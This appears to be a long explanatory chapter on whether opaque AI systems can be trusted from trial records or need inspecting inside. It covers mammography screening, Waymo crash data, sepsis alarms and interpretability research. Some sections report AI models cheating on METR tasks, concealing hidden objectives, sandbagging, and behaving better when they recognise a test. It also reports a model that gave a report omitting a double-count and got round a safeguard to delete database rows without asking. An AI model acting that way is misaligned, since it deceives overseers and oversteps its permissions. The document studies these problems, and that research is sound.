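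The safest conclusion is that the AI procedure reduced radiologists' work. It cut the number of readings by 44%, which would mean that nearly nine scans in ten had one reader instead of two, and the women did no worse by the trial's main measure. That is a substantial benefit where radiologists are scarce, and the trial could establish it without anyone needing to know which features of a scan the system used.

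The trial doesn't show what the system would do without radiologists, because no group of women was screened by the system alone. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from that of highlighting parts of them. AJMC lists other limits, including that the trial covered one country and one round of screening, and that less experienced radiologists might get different results. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each scan, so the system would save much less reading there.

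### Driverless cars

Nobody has assigned journeys to driverless cars at random, so judging their record requires a fair comparison with human drivers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its software relies heavily on neural networks, though a car can send remote staff a request for advice in an unusual situation.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study done for Waymo, is the newest peer-reviewed comparison that the company lists. It compares 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with police records of human crashes in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with reported injuries, with airbags going off, and with suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction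 was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with injuries were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and crashes with airbags going off were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the eleven types of crash was significantly more common.

Waymo has since extended the count to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, using the same methods. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Over that distance, the rates amount to about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers.

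Waymo adjusts the human figure in two ways that someone might question. It assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and its human rate for San Francisco is 6.71, more than three times its figure for Phoenix. But even compared with the human rate for Phoenix, the San Francisco cars would have 66% fewer injury crashes. The result doesn't seem to depend on either adjustment.

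In an outside check, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles from the same places and years. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the sort people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was 4% higher.

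The IIHS researchers had to judge from the crash reports which incidents a reasonable person would have reported. They kept 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. If they had judged more loosely and kept 96, the estimate would have fallen to 52%, which is still a clear reduction. The human judgement therefore matters about as much as the chance variation.

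IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This method covers every company that files crash reports, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often than human drivers do.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's cars didn't use freeways during the IIHS study, and that they often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbags are also down by 82%. This answers the point about empty cars but not the one about freeways. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models, so newer cars don't explain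 the difference.

The comparison with an average driver includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Someone choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want to know how often taxi drivers crash, which Waymo says can't be determined from public data. Waymo also says it hasn't driven enough miles to test for a difference in deaths alone, which is expected because fatal crashes are rare.

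### A true prediction that would have misled doctors

Zerilli's example of a system that counts asthma as a favourable sign in pneumonia patients comes from a real project. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, and his colleagues describe it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method whose weights people can read. But another program, trained on the same data, produced a readable rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

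The rule was true of the patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. The researchers expected that the neural network had learned the same rule. They could have corrected for asthma, but they didn't know what other rules like this the network had learned, so they decided not to use it on patients.

More data wouldn't have helped. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 15% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% will match the old records of patients who received intensive care, however many there are. The prediction becomes wrong only when a hospital acts on it and sends the patients home.

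Caruana and his colleagues later built a readable model that was about as accurate on pneumonia data as the best opaque ones they tried. Doctors could see the asthma effect in this model and remove it. Researchers have therefore had a way to deal with this problem for some time, at least for data made up of meaningful features.

### Sepsis alarms

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, kills many hospital patients, and early treatment helps. Epic, which sells medical record software, built a model into its product to warn staff when a patient was at risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals used Epic's model, unlike the one described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, which researchers held back.

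*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version of Epic's sepsis model as a regression with fixed weights. A person could have followed the calculation, but it was proprietary. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alarm setting they examined, it missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

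Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of the variation probably comes from which predictions the testers counted. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) found an AUC of 0.62 when they included predictions made after doctors had already begun to suspect sepsis, and 0.47 when they left those out. Including these later predictions can raise a model's score, but an alarm that follows the doctor's own suspicion doesn't help the patient.

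Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the first, and each hospital trains it on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, a clear improvement on the first version. But staff still received a great many alarms, most of them false, and results varied so much between institutions that the paper recommends each hospital test the model for itself. These figures don't show whether using the model reduced deaths.

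### Losing at Go to a weak player

Programs that play the board game Go have about the best track records of any opaque systems, having beaten professionals for years. In 2022 researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won most of its games against KataGo by steering play into positions that good players rarely create, even though amateurs could easily beat it. A strong amateur then learned the method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, but researchers then found new ways to beat the improved versions.

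Thousands of wins against good players couldn't have revealed this weakness, because good players had no reason to play that way. Suppose a position that defeats the program comes up once in 10,000 ordinary games. Testers will probably never see it, but an opponent who knows about it can try to create it in every game. A success rate is therefore a much poorer guide when somebody gains from making a system fail, as with fraud detectors and spam filters. It is more reliable for mammography software, because tumours don't change in response to the software.

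### One model with three scores

In MASAI and the crash studies, people could mostly agree on what had happened to a patient or a car, but it can be hard to decide whether an AI model that writes software has succeeded.

METR, a nonprofit group that tests AI models, estimates how long a task a model can handle. It gives a model tasks that take skilled people different amounts of time and fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

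$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for a task, $\beta$ is how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the "50% time horizon", the value of $t$ at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a horizon of ten hours doesn't mean the model can work for ten hours.

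METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The resulting estimate depends on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
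|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those four tasks are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Depending on the rule, the same results could put its horizon well below 20 hours, at 20 hours, or well above it.

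METR normally counts cheating as failure. That suits an employer who wants a program that works, but it may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had found no way to cheat. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that those tasks were no harder for the model than the rest. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for defeating the test.

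METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The confidence intervals account for chance under one scoring rule, but not for the choice of rule, and both 71 and 270 are outside the first interval. METR used other test scores and the general trend in AI to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. It also says that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3 hours depends partly on how METR set the tasks. Any cheating METR failed to detect would count as success under all three rules.

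### What a randomized trial of an opaque system establishes

If two randomly assigned groups fare differently by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference, and we can conclude this without understanding the treatment. This reasoning works as well for a neural network as for a pill. A trial in which hospitals acted on the pneumonia model's advice could have revealed a danger that old records couldn't.

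But a trial might also have missed the danger to patients with asthma. Suppose there are 1,000 pneumonia patients in each group, 100 of them with asthma. Under ordinary care, 5 of the asthmatics and 90 of the others die, for a total of 95. Following the model's advice reduces deaths among the others to 75, but the asthmatics are sent home and 15 of them die, for a total of 90. The trial would report slightly fewer deaths with the model, even though three times as many asthmatics died. To find this, researchers would have to look at the asthmatics separately, and they would need a reason to do so. The MASAI researchers did check sensitivity by age and breast density and found the same pattern throughout, but according to AJMC they did not record race or ethnicity.

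A trial establishes the average effect of one version of a system, used in one way, in one setting. MASAI's result might not hold in a clinic that used the same software to replace both readers, or in one where busy radiologists looked only at the highlighted areas.

Monitoring after release can fill some of these gaps. It covers far more people than any trial and can continue for decades, so it can pick up rare harms and slow changes. A screening programme could learn whether finding the extra cancers in the AI group leads to fewer advanced cancers in later rounds. But monitoring usually lacks a comparison group. If interval cancers fall after a country adopts AI, better scanners might be the cause. Clinics can provide a comparison by introducing the system on different dates, in an order chosen by lot, so that those using it can be compared with those still waiting.

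### Why an update reopens the question

Hospitals can't keep using the version that did well in the trial forever, because the cases it handles can change. Hatherley gives the examples of a hospital replacing its record software, richer people moving into the district, and news of a celebrity's illness bringing in many worried patients who would otherwise have stayed at home. Developers respond by retraining the system on newer data.

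Hatherley cites evidence that retraining a model on more data sometimes lowers its overall accuracy, or its accuracy for the group it already serves worst, and that presenting the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. If each hospital retrains its own copy, as with Epic's second version, the same product can give two hospitals different answers about identical patients, so its record at one is only indirect evidence of how it performs at the other.

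An update can do harm even when the new version is more accurate. People learn through use when to rely on a system. In experiments that Hatherley cites, teams of people and AI did much worse just after an update, because the people were still relying on what they had learned about the old version. They recovered once they had learned when to rely on the new one. A radiologist who has learned to trust the software on one kind of shadow could make more mistakes if an update makes it less reliable on that kind.

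Trials are too slow to repeat for every version. The MASAI trial screened women in 2021 and 2022, and its interval cancer results came out in January 2026. Developers can run a new version on the stored scans within days to see whether it flags the same cancers. This check is valuable, but it doesn't show how radiologists will react to the new version. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical software get certain planned changes approved in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. This seems a sensible compromise, as long as the tests would catch the ways an update could hurt patients.

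Waymo's record combines many versions of its software. Waymo says that splitting up the miles would leave too few crashes to analyse, and it relies on separate tests before each release. It is right about the numbers. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. Over the first 5 million miles, the expected number of such crashes would be about 7 instead of 3. An alarm set to go off at eight or more crashes would do so only 2% of the time with the old version, but it would catch the bad update only about a third of the time. After 50 million miles, the expected number would be 67 instead of 34, and the problem would be obvious. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so that would take months. Until then the combined record would still look excellent, and even the bad version would crash 64% less often than people.

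### Drugs that nobody could explain

Doctors have used metformin for diabetes since the 1950s, and researchers still disagree about exactly how it lowers blood sugar. Lithium has been used to treat mania for even longer, with no agreed explanation of how it works. Regulators approved both drugs because patients did better on them. London's argument from aspirin also applies to both drugs and to a mammography system that has done well in a trial.

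A good explanation can also badly mislead doctors. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of a higher risk of death, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide because these drugs suppressed them. Doctors had been measuring the drugs' effect on the heartbeat instead of on survival. In a trial of 1,498 such patients, 63 of the 755 who took one of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

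The comparison with software fails in several ways, though. Old trials of metformin are still evidence about it because the tablet contains the same molecule as it did decades ago, whereas an updated network may have different weights throughout. Human bodies also differ less between hospitals than cameras, record systems and staff routines do. There are exceptions, such as codeine, which is useless or dangerous for people with certain genes, but drug researchers know to look for such differences.

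A drug with an unknown mechanism is also better understood than an opaque neural network. Before approval, its makers measure how the body absorbs and removes it, what dose is poisonous, and which other medicines interfere with it. Half a dose usually has a weaker effect than a full one. A neural network often has no equivalent of a dose to keep within safe limits, since even a change in an image's lighting or angle can disrupt its answer, as Hatherley notes.

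Most medical AI also hasn't faced the patient trials that new drugs normally need, because the Food and Drug Administration has cleared most AI devices based on their similarity to devices already on the market. The analogy with drugs supports the system in MASAI far better than it supports the first Epic model, which hospitals adopted without a trial of whether it helped patients. An AI model that detects a test might also behave differently during it, which a drug can't do.

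## Studies that look inside systems with good results

Trials measure a system's effects on patients or passengers. Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a neural network as it works, and sometimes learn things that its answers don't show. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model correctly answered 95, and when they asked how, it described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the one. But inside the network they found two calculations running side by side, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. Checking the answer could not have shown this, because both methods give 95.

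### How researchers read and change internal states

For each word that a language model processes, its neurons produce a long list of numbers, known as activations. A probe is a simple formula that tries to read one fact from this list. To build one, researchers might run a model on some prompts that tell it to expect a test and others that tell it to expect a real user. They average the activations for each set and subtract:

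$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{test}} - \bar{h}_{\text{user}}.$$

They then score a new prompt by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number in $d$ and adding the results. Suppose a tiny network has two neurons, with average activations of (3, 1) on the test prompts and (1, 1) on the others. Then $d = (2, 0)$, and the two averages score 6 and 2. A new prompt with activations (2.8, 5) scores 5.6, so the probe classes it as a test.

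A probe can only find what researchers thought to look for. To search more widely, they can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list of activations by combining a few patterns from a large dictionary. These patterns are called features. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and identify what those texts have in common.

A probe or feature may pick up information that the model never uses. Researchers can check by steering the model, which means changing its activations, for instance by adding a multiple of $d$, and seeing how its behaviour changes. If the model behaves worse whenever they steer it away from "test", its good behaviour probably depended partly on that direction. Because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model, a careful study also tries random directions.

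### A blind search for a hidden objective

Language models learn partly from a reward model, a separate program that scores their answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model invented documents describing dozens of faults in reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these faults and to conceal this. It also exploited faults that appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models would reward.

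Four teams who knew none of this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could examine its internals and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send it prompts, as a customer can, and failed. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and behavioural techniques such as having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. That message may reveal information the model has learned to leave out of its replies.

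The audit showed that people can find a model's hidden objective. It is weaker evidence that looking inside the model helps, because the fourth team lacked both the training data and the model's internals. Someone who has read the training documents about chocolate has little need to inspect neurons to guess what the model learned from them, although a feature that responds to mentions of scoring programs could help a team decide what to search for.

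### Whether internal tools beat good questions

Two larger comparisons in 2026 mostly favoured behavioural methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden habits each, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to them. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its habit. The table shows how often one of the guesses was right.

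| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a program that has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a program that has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a program that starts the model's answers in many ways | 51.6% |
| Chat, and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Internal tools helped with some models. Sheshadri and colleagues tried five, which raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit but lowered it by almost 4 points on the models with the strongest training against confessing. The investigator discovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 when a program wrote the start of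 the model's answers.

Some of these failures were the investigator's fault. When a model cheated at programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A human expert might have followed up on those features. Steering towards honesty caused failures more directly, because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have.

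Behavioural tools may also succeed because the models they are tested on reveal their biases too freely. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditor without internal access did much better on models that readily stated their planted bias, with a correlation of 0.79. A model that rarely mentions its bias would be a harder test.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, each using between one and four of ten facts. A rule might be to say yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to state their true rule, a third learned to state a false one based on other facts, and a third were not trained to explain their decisions. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and tried to predict the rest.

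When models stated their true rules, reading their explanations worked at least as well as any tool that examined their internals. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools that measure how strongly each fact influences the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Their readings mostly reflected which facts the model had been given and provided little information about which ones decided the answer.

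Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal reading can add:

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \leq \sqrt{I/2}.$$

Here $I$ is the information that the reading gives about the model's next decision, beyond what its past decisions and its explanation already give. If those already settle the next decision, $I$ is zero and looking inside can't help. The formula measures information in nats, and the answer to a yes-or-no question carries about 0.69 nats when both answers are equally likely. The formula would allow a gain of 5 points from as little as 0.005 nats, so the tools that did best in *Pando* may have extracted very little information.

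Neither studying a model's behaviour nor studying its internals is a dependable way to tell whether it is doing badly on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, describes a contest in which one team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team couldn't reliably tell them from honest models by either method. Training a model briefly on a correct answer brought out hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too.

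### When a model recognises the test

London advises asking for evidence of accuracy before asking for an explanation, which assumes that a system will behave the same way after a trial as during it. That assumption seems safe for mammography software, but a language model can often recognise a test from its wording or artificial setting. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained experimental versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also wrote more often that they were probably facing a test. When the researchers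 edited the models' written reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the reasoning mentioned a test and more common if it didn't. So some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

If a model recognises a share $s$ of its tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

$$m_{\text{test}} = s\,m_{\text{aware}} + (1-s)\,m_{\text{unaware}}.$$

Suppose the system never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and never mistakes real use for a test. A measured misbehaviour rate of 0.4% would then mean a rate of 0.8% in real use if the system recognised half the tests, and 4% if it recognised nine in ten. The correction therefore depends on $s$, the share of tests the system recognises, which nobody can observe directly.

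Most published figures measure how often a model mentions being in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did so in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days with the model, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

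OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks is more reassuring. Astra mentioned a test in 9.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The tasks were also fairly realistic. When another model was shown pairs of real and simulated endings and had to pick the real one, it picked Astra's simulated ending 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

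A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared two Anthropic models. When asked after the tests, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of them and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 had the seemingly better rate of unprompted mentions, at 2.3% of cases compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives similar findings from the institute. Opus 5 raised the possibility of a test in 9.8% of runs of one evaluation, but when asked to tell real data from an imitation, it was correct 95% of the time. Being able to answer such a question doesn't prove that a model had the answer in mind while it was working.

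### Reading and suppressing unspoken awareness

Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness in Opus 5 with a tool that translates activations into short phrases. While auditing expenses in one task, the model noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote that it would include both and note the overlap. The tool's phrases for the same moment included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

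In another task, a safeguard stopped the model from deleting database rows, and the model got round it without asking. The tool's phrases from just before the model did this suggested that it assumed the user had already agreed. If that reading is right, the model was mistaken about permission, which would call for a different remedy from deliberate disobedience. The model's actions alone couldn't show which had happened. Anthropic took these readings from an early version of the model, mostly on transcripts that had already raised concern, so the readings don't show how common such states are.

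Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested whether such tools are reliable. They trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its written reasoning. They then applied three kinds of tool to the activations from before the symbol appeared. None of the tools had access to the symbol's meaning. Across four sets of prompts, the median AUC was 0.66 for the best probe, 0.72 for the best reading from a tool that converts activations into likely words, and 0.63 for the best reading from a model trained to answer questions about activations. Guessing would give 0.5.

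The symbol is an imperfect record of what the model recognised. The model added it to nearly every answer on a multiple-choice exam, but to only 5% of answers on a test of harmful requests. On the harmful requests, the original model had voiced suspicion of a test about 14% of the time. So a tool might have been right in some cases that counted as errors. But telling the model that it wasn't facing a test cut the symbol's rate to below 1%, which suggests the symbol tracks something about tests.

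These results make it harder to interpret attempts to use steering to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing internal signs of this awareness in that model modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions. The model may have been behaving well because it recognised tests. Suspecting a test may also be part of how it recognises a harmful request, in which case the same suspicion would protect real users.

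*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern, in which cooperation with misuse increased and deception changed little. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic found a modest effect on deception, slightly larger than in earlier models. The summary also reports that internal readings indicated awareness in about 29% of scenarios for Mythos Preview, and treats the model's behaviour in the other 71% as a more reliable signal. That is reasonable only if the readings catch most cases of awareness, which Donnelly and colleagues give reason to doubt. Steering has the same weakness, since researchers can suppress only the signs they have found.

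### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

Inspecting a system has sometimes recovered reasons that people can use. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside it for ideas that human players lack. They searched for directions in its activations that separated the lines of play it selected from those it searched and rejected. They kept a direction only if it contained information missing from human games and another program could learn the idea from examples.

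Four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and tried again with new positions based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

These percentages correspond to 13 correct moves out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after, and the smallest gain was one move. The study had no comparison group, so the second set of positions may have been easier. It also counted a move as correct only if it agreed with AlphaZero's choice.

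The grandmasters' comments are better evidence that they had learned something. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero's line first moved the bishop further forward, to provoke a pawn advance that would leave the opponent's king easier to attack, and then retreated it to that same square. After seeing this line, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever and explained what it provoked, a reason that Schut and colleagues hadn't supplied in words.

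The study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn in this way, because the researchers had discarded the ideas that their other program couldn't learn. The pupils were also among the best players in the world.

### How much of a model anyone can explain

Explaining one case leaves most of a network unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their methods gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts they had explained only part of what the model was doing.

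A plausible reading can also be wrong. One of the probes that Donnelly and colleagues tried had an AUC of 0.93 for detecting awareness on a set of reasoning problems. But every prompt in that set began with "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.97. On the other three sets of prompts, the probe did no better than chance. Someone who had tested it only on the reasoning problems could easily have believed that it detected awareness.

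Labels for features carry the same risk. If a feature is active on a hundred texts about fraud, it might respond to fraud, to legal language or to large sums of money. A researcher can try texts that separate these possibilities, but can only test the possibilities they think of. An intervention is a stronger check because it shows that a direction affects behaviour, though it doesn't prove that the label is right.

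### Whether trust requires inspection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that it is unacceptable for people to remain ignorant of how such powerful AI systems work. He hoped for a kind of brain scan that could reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027. The argument is strongest for models that could deceive their testers, because more tests of the same kind may not expose the deception. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic warns that a sufficiently clever model could fool the company's assessments, and it uses readings from inside the model as a check that doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also says Astra's results show that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading what a model writes.

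In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of models, replied to hopes like Amodei's. He doubted that either internal or behavioural methods would give high confidence that an advanced model is safe. Researchers might find signs of deception, but if they found none, their tools might have missed them. He still thought internal methods were worth using as one safeguard among several, including to make a model less aware that it is being tested.

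Results from 2026 mostly support his caution. Zhong and colleagues planted simple rules in small models and still found the rules hard to recover. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic states some verdicts more confidently than its methods warrant, partly because most of the evaluators were from the same family of models as the one they were judging. The same worry applies to the Opus 5 readings, since a Claude model searched them for problems and Claude grouped the findings before people reviewed them.

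If Amodei is right that people need to understand these systems, and Nanda is right that they can't yet do so reliably, then some models are unfit for the most dangerous uses, however good their records. A weak internal check can still be useful. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and internal checks miss 50%. If the misses are independent, using both leaves 10% undetected, but if the internal checks miss every model that the tests miss, 20% still go undetected. Nobody has measured how much the two kinds of failure overlap in advanced models.

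These studies don't show that every opaque system needs inspection. The MASAI trial didn't need it, because nothing suggests that the screening software treats trial patients differently from other patients. Inspection would be more useful before a hospital used the software with a new mammography machine.

### Customs and intuitions that nobody can rerun

Researchers can restore a network to the same state, change one internal number and run it again on the same input. They can't do this with a custom or an intuition. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't erase a shopper's memory of choosing stockings and have her choose again with one thought suppressed. Brain scans of a surgeon would show far less than researchers can record from a network.

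People may act differently when an anthropologist is watching, as a diviner's clients might out of politeness. This matters less when a custom acts on something physical, such as a manioc root. Dufour could test the manioc recipe whatever the cooks believed about it, and measuring the cyanide in a root doesn't change how much is there.
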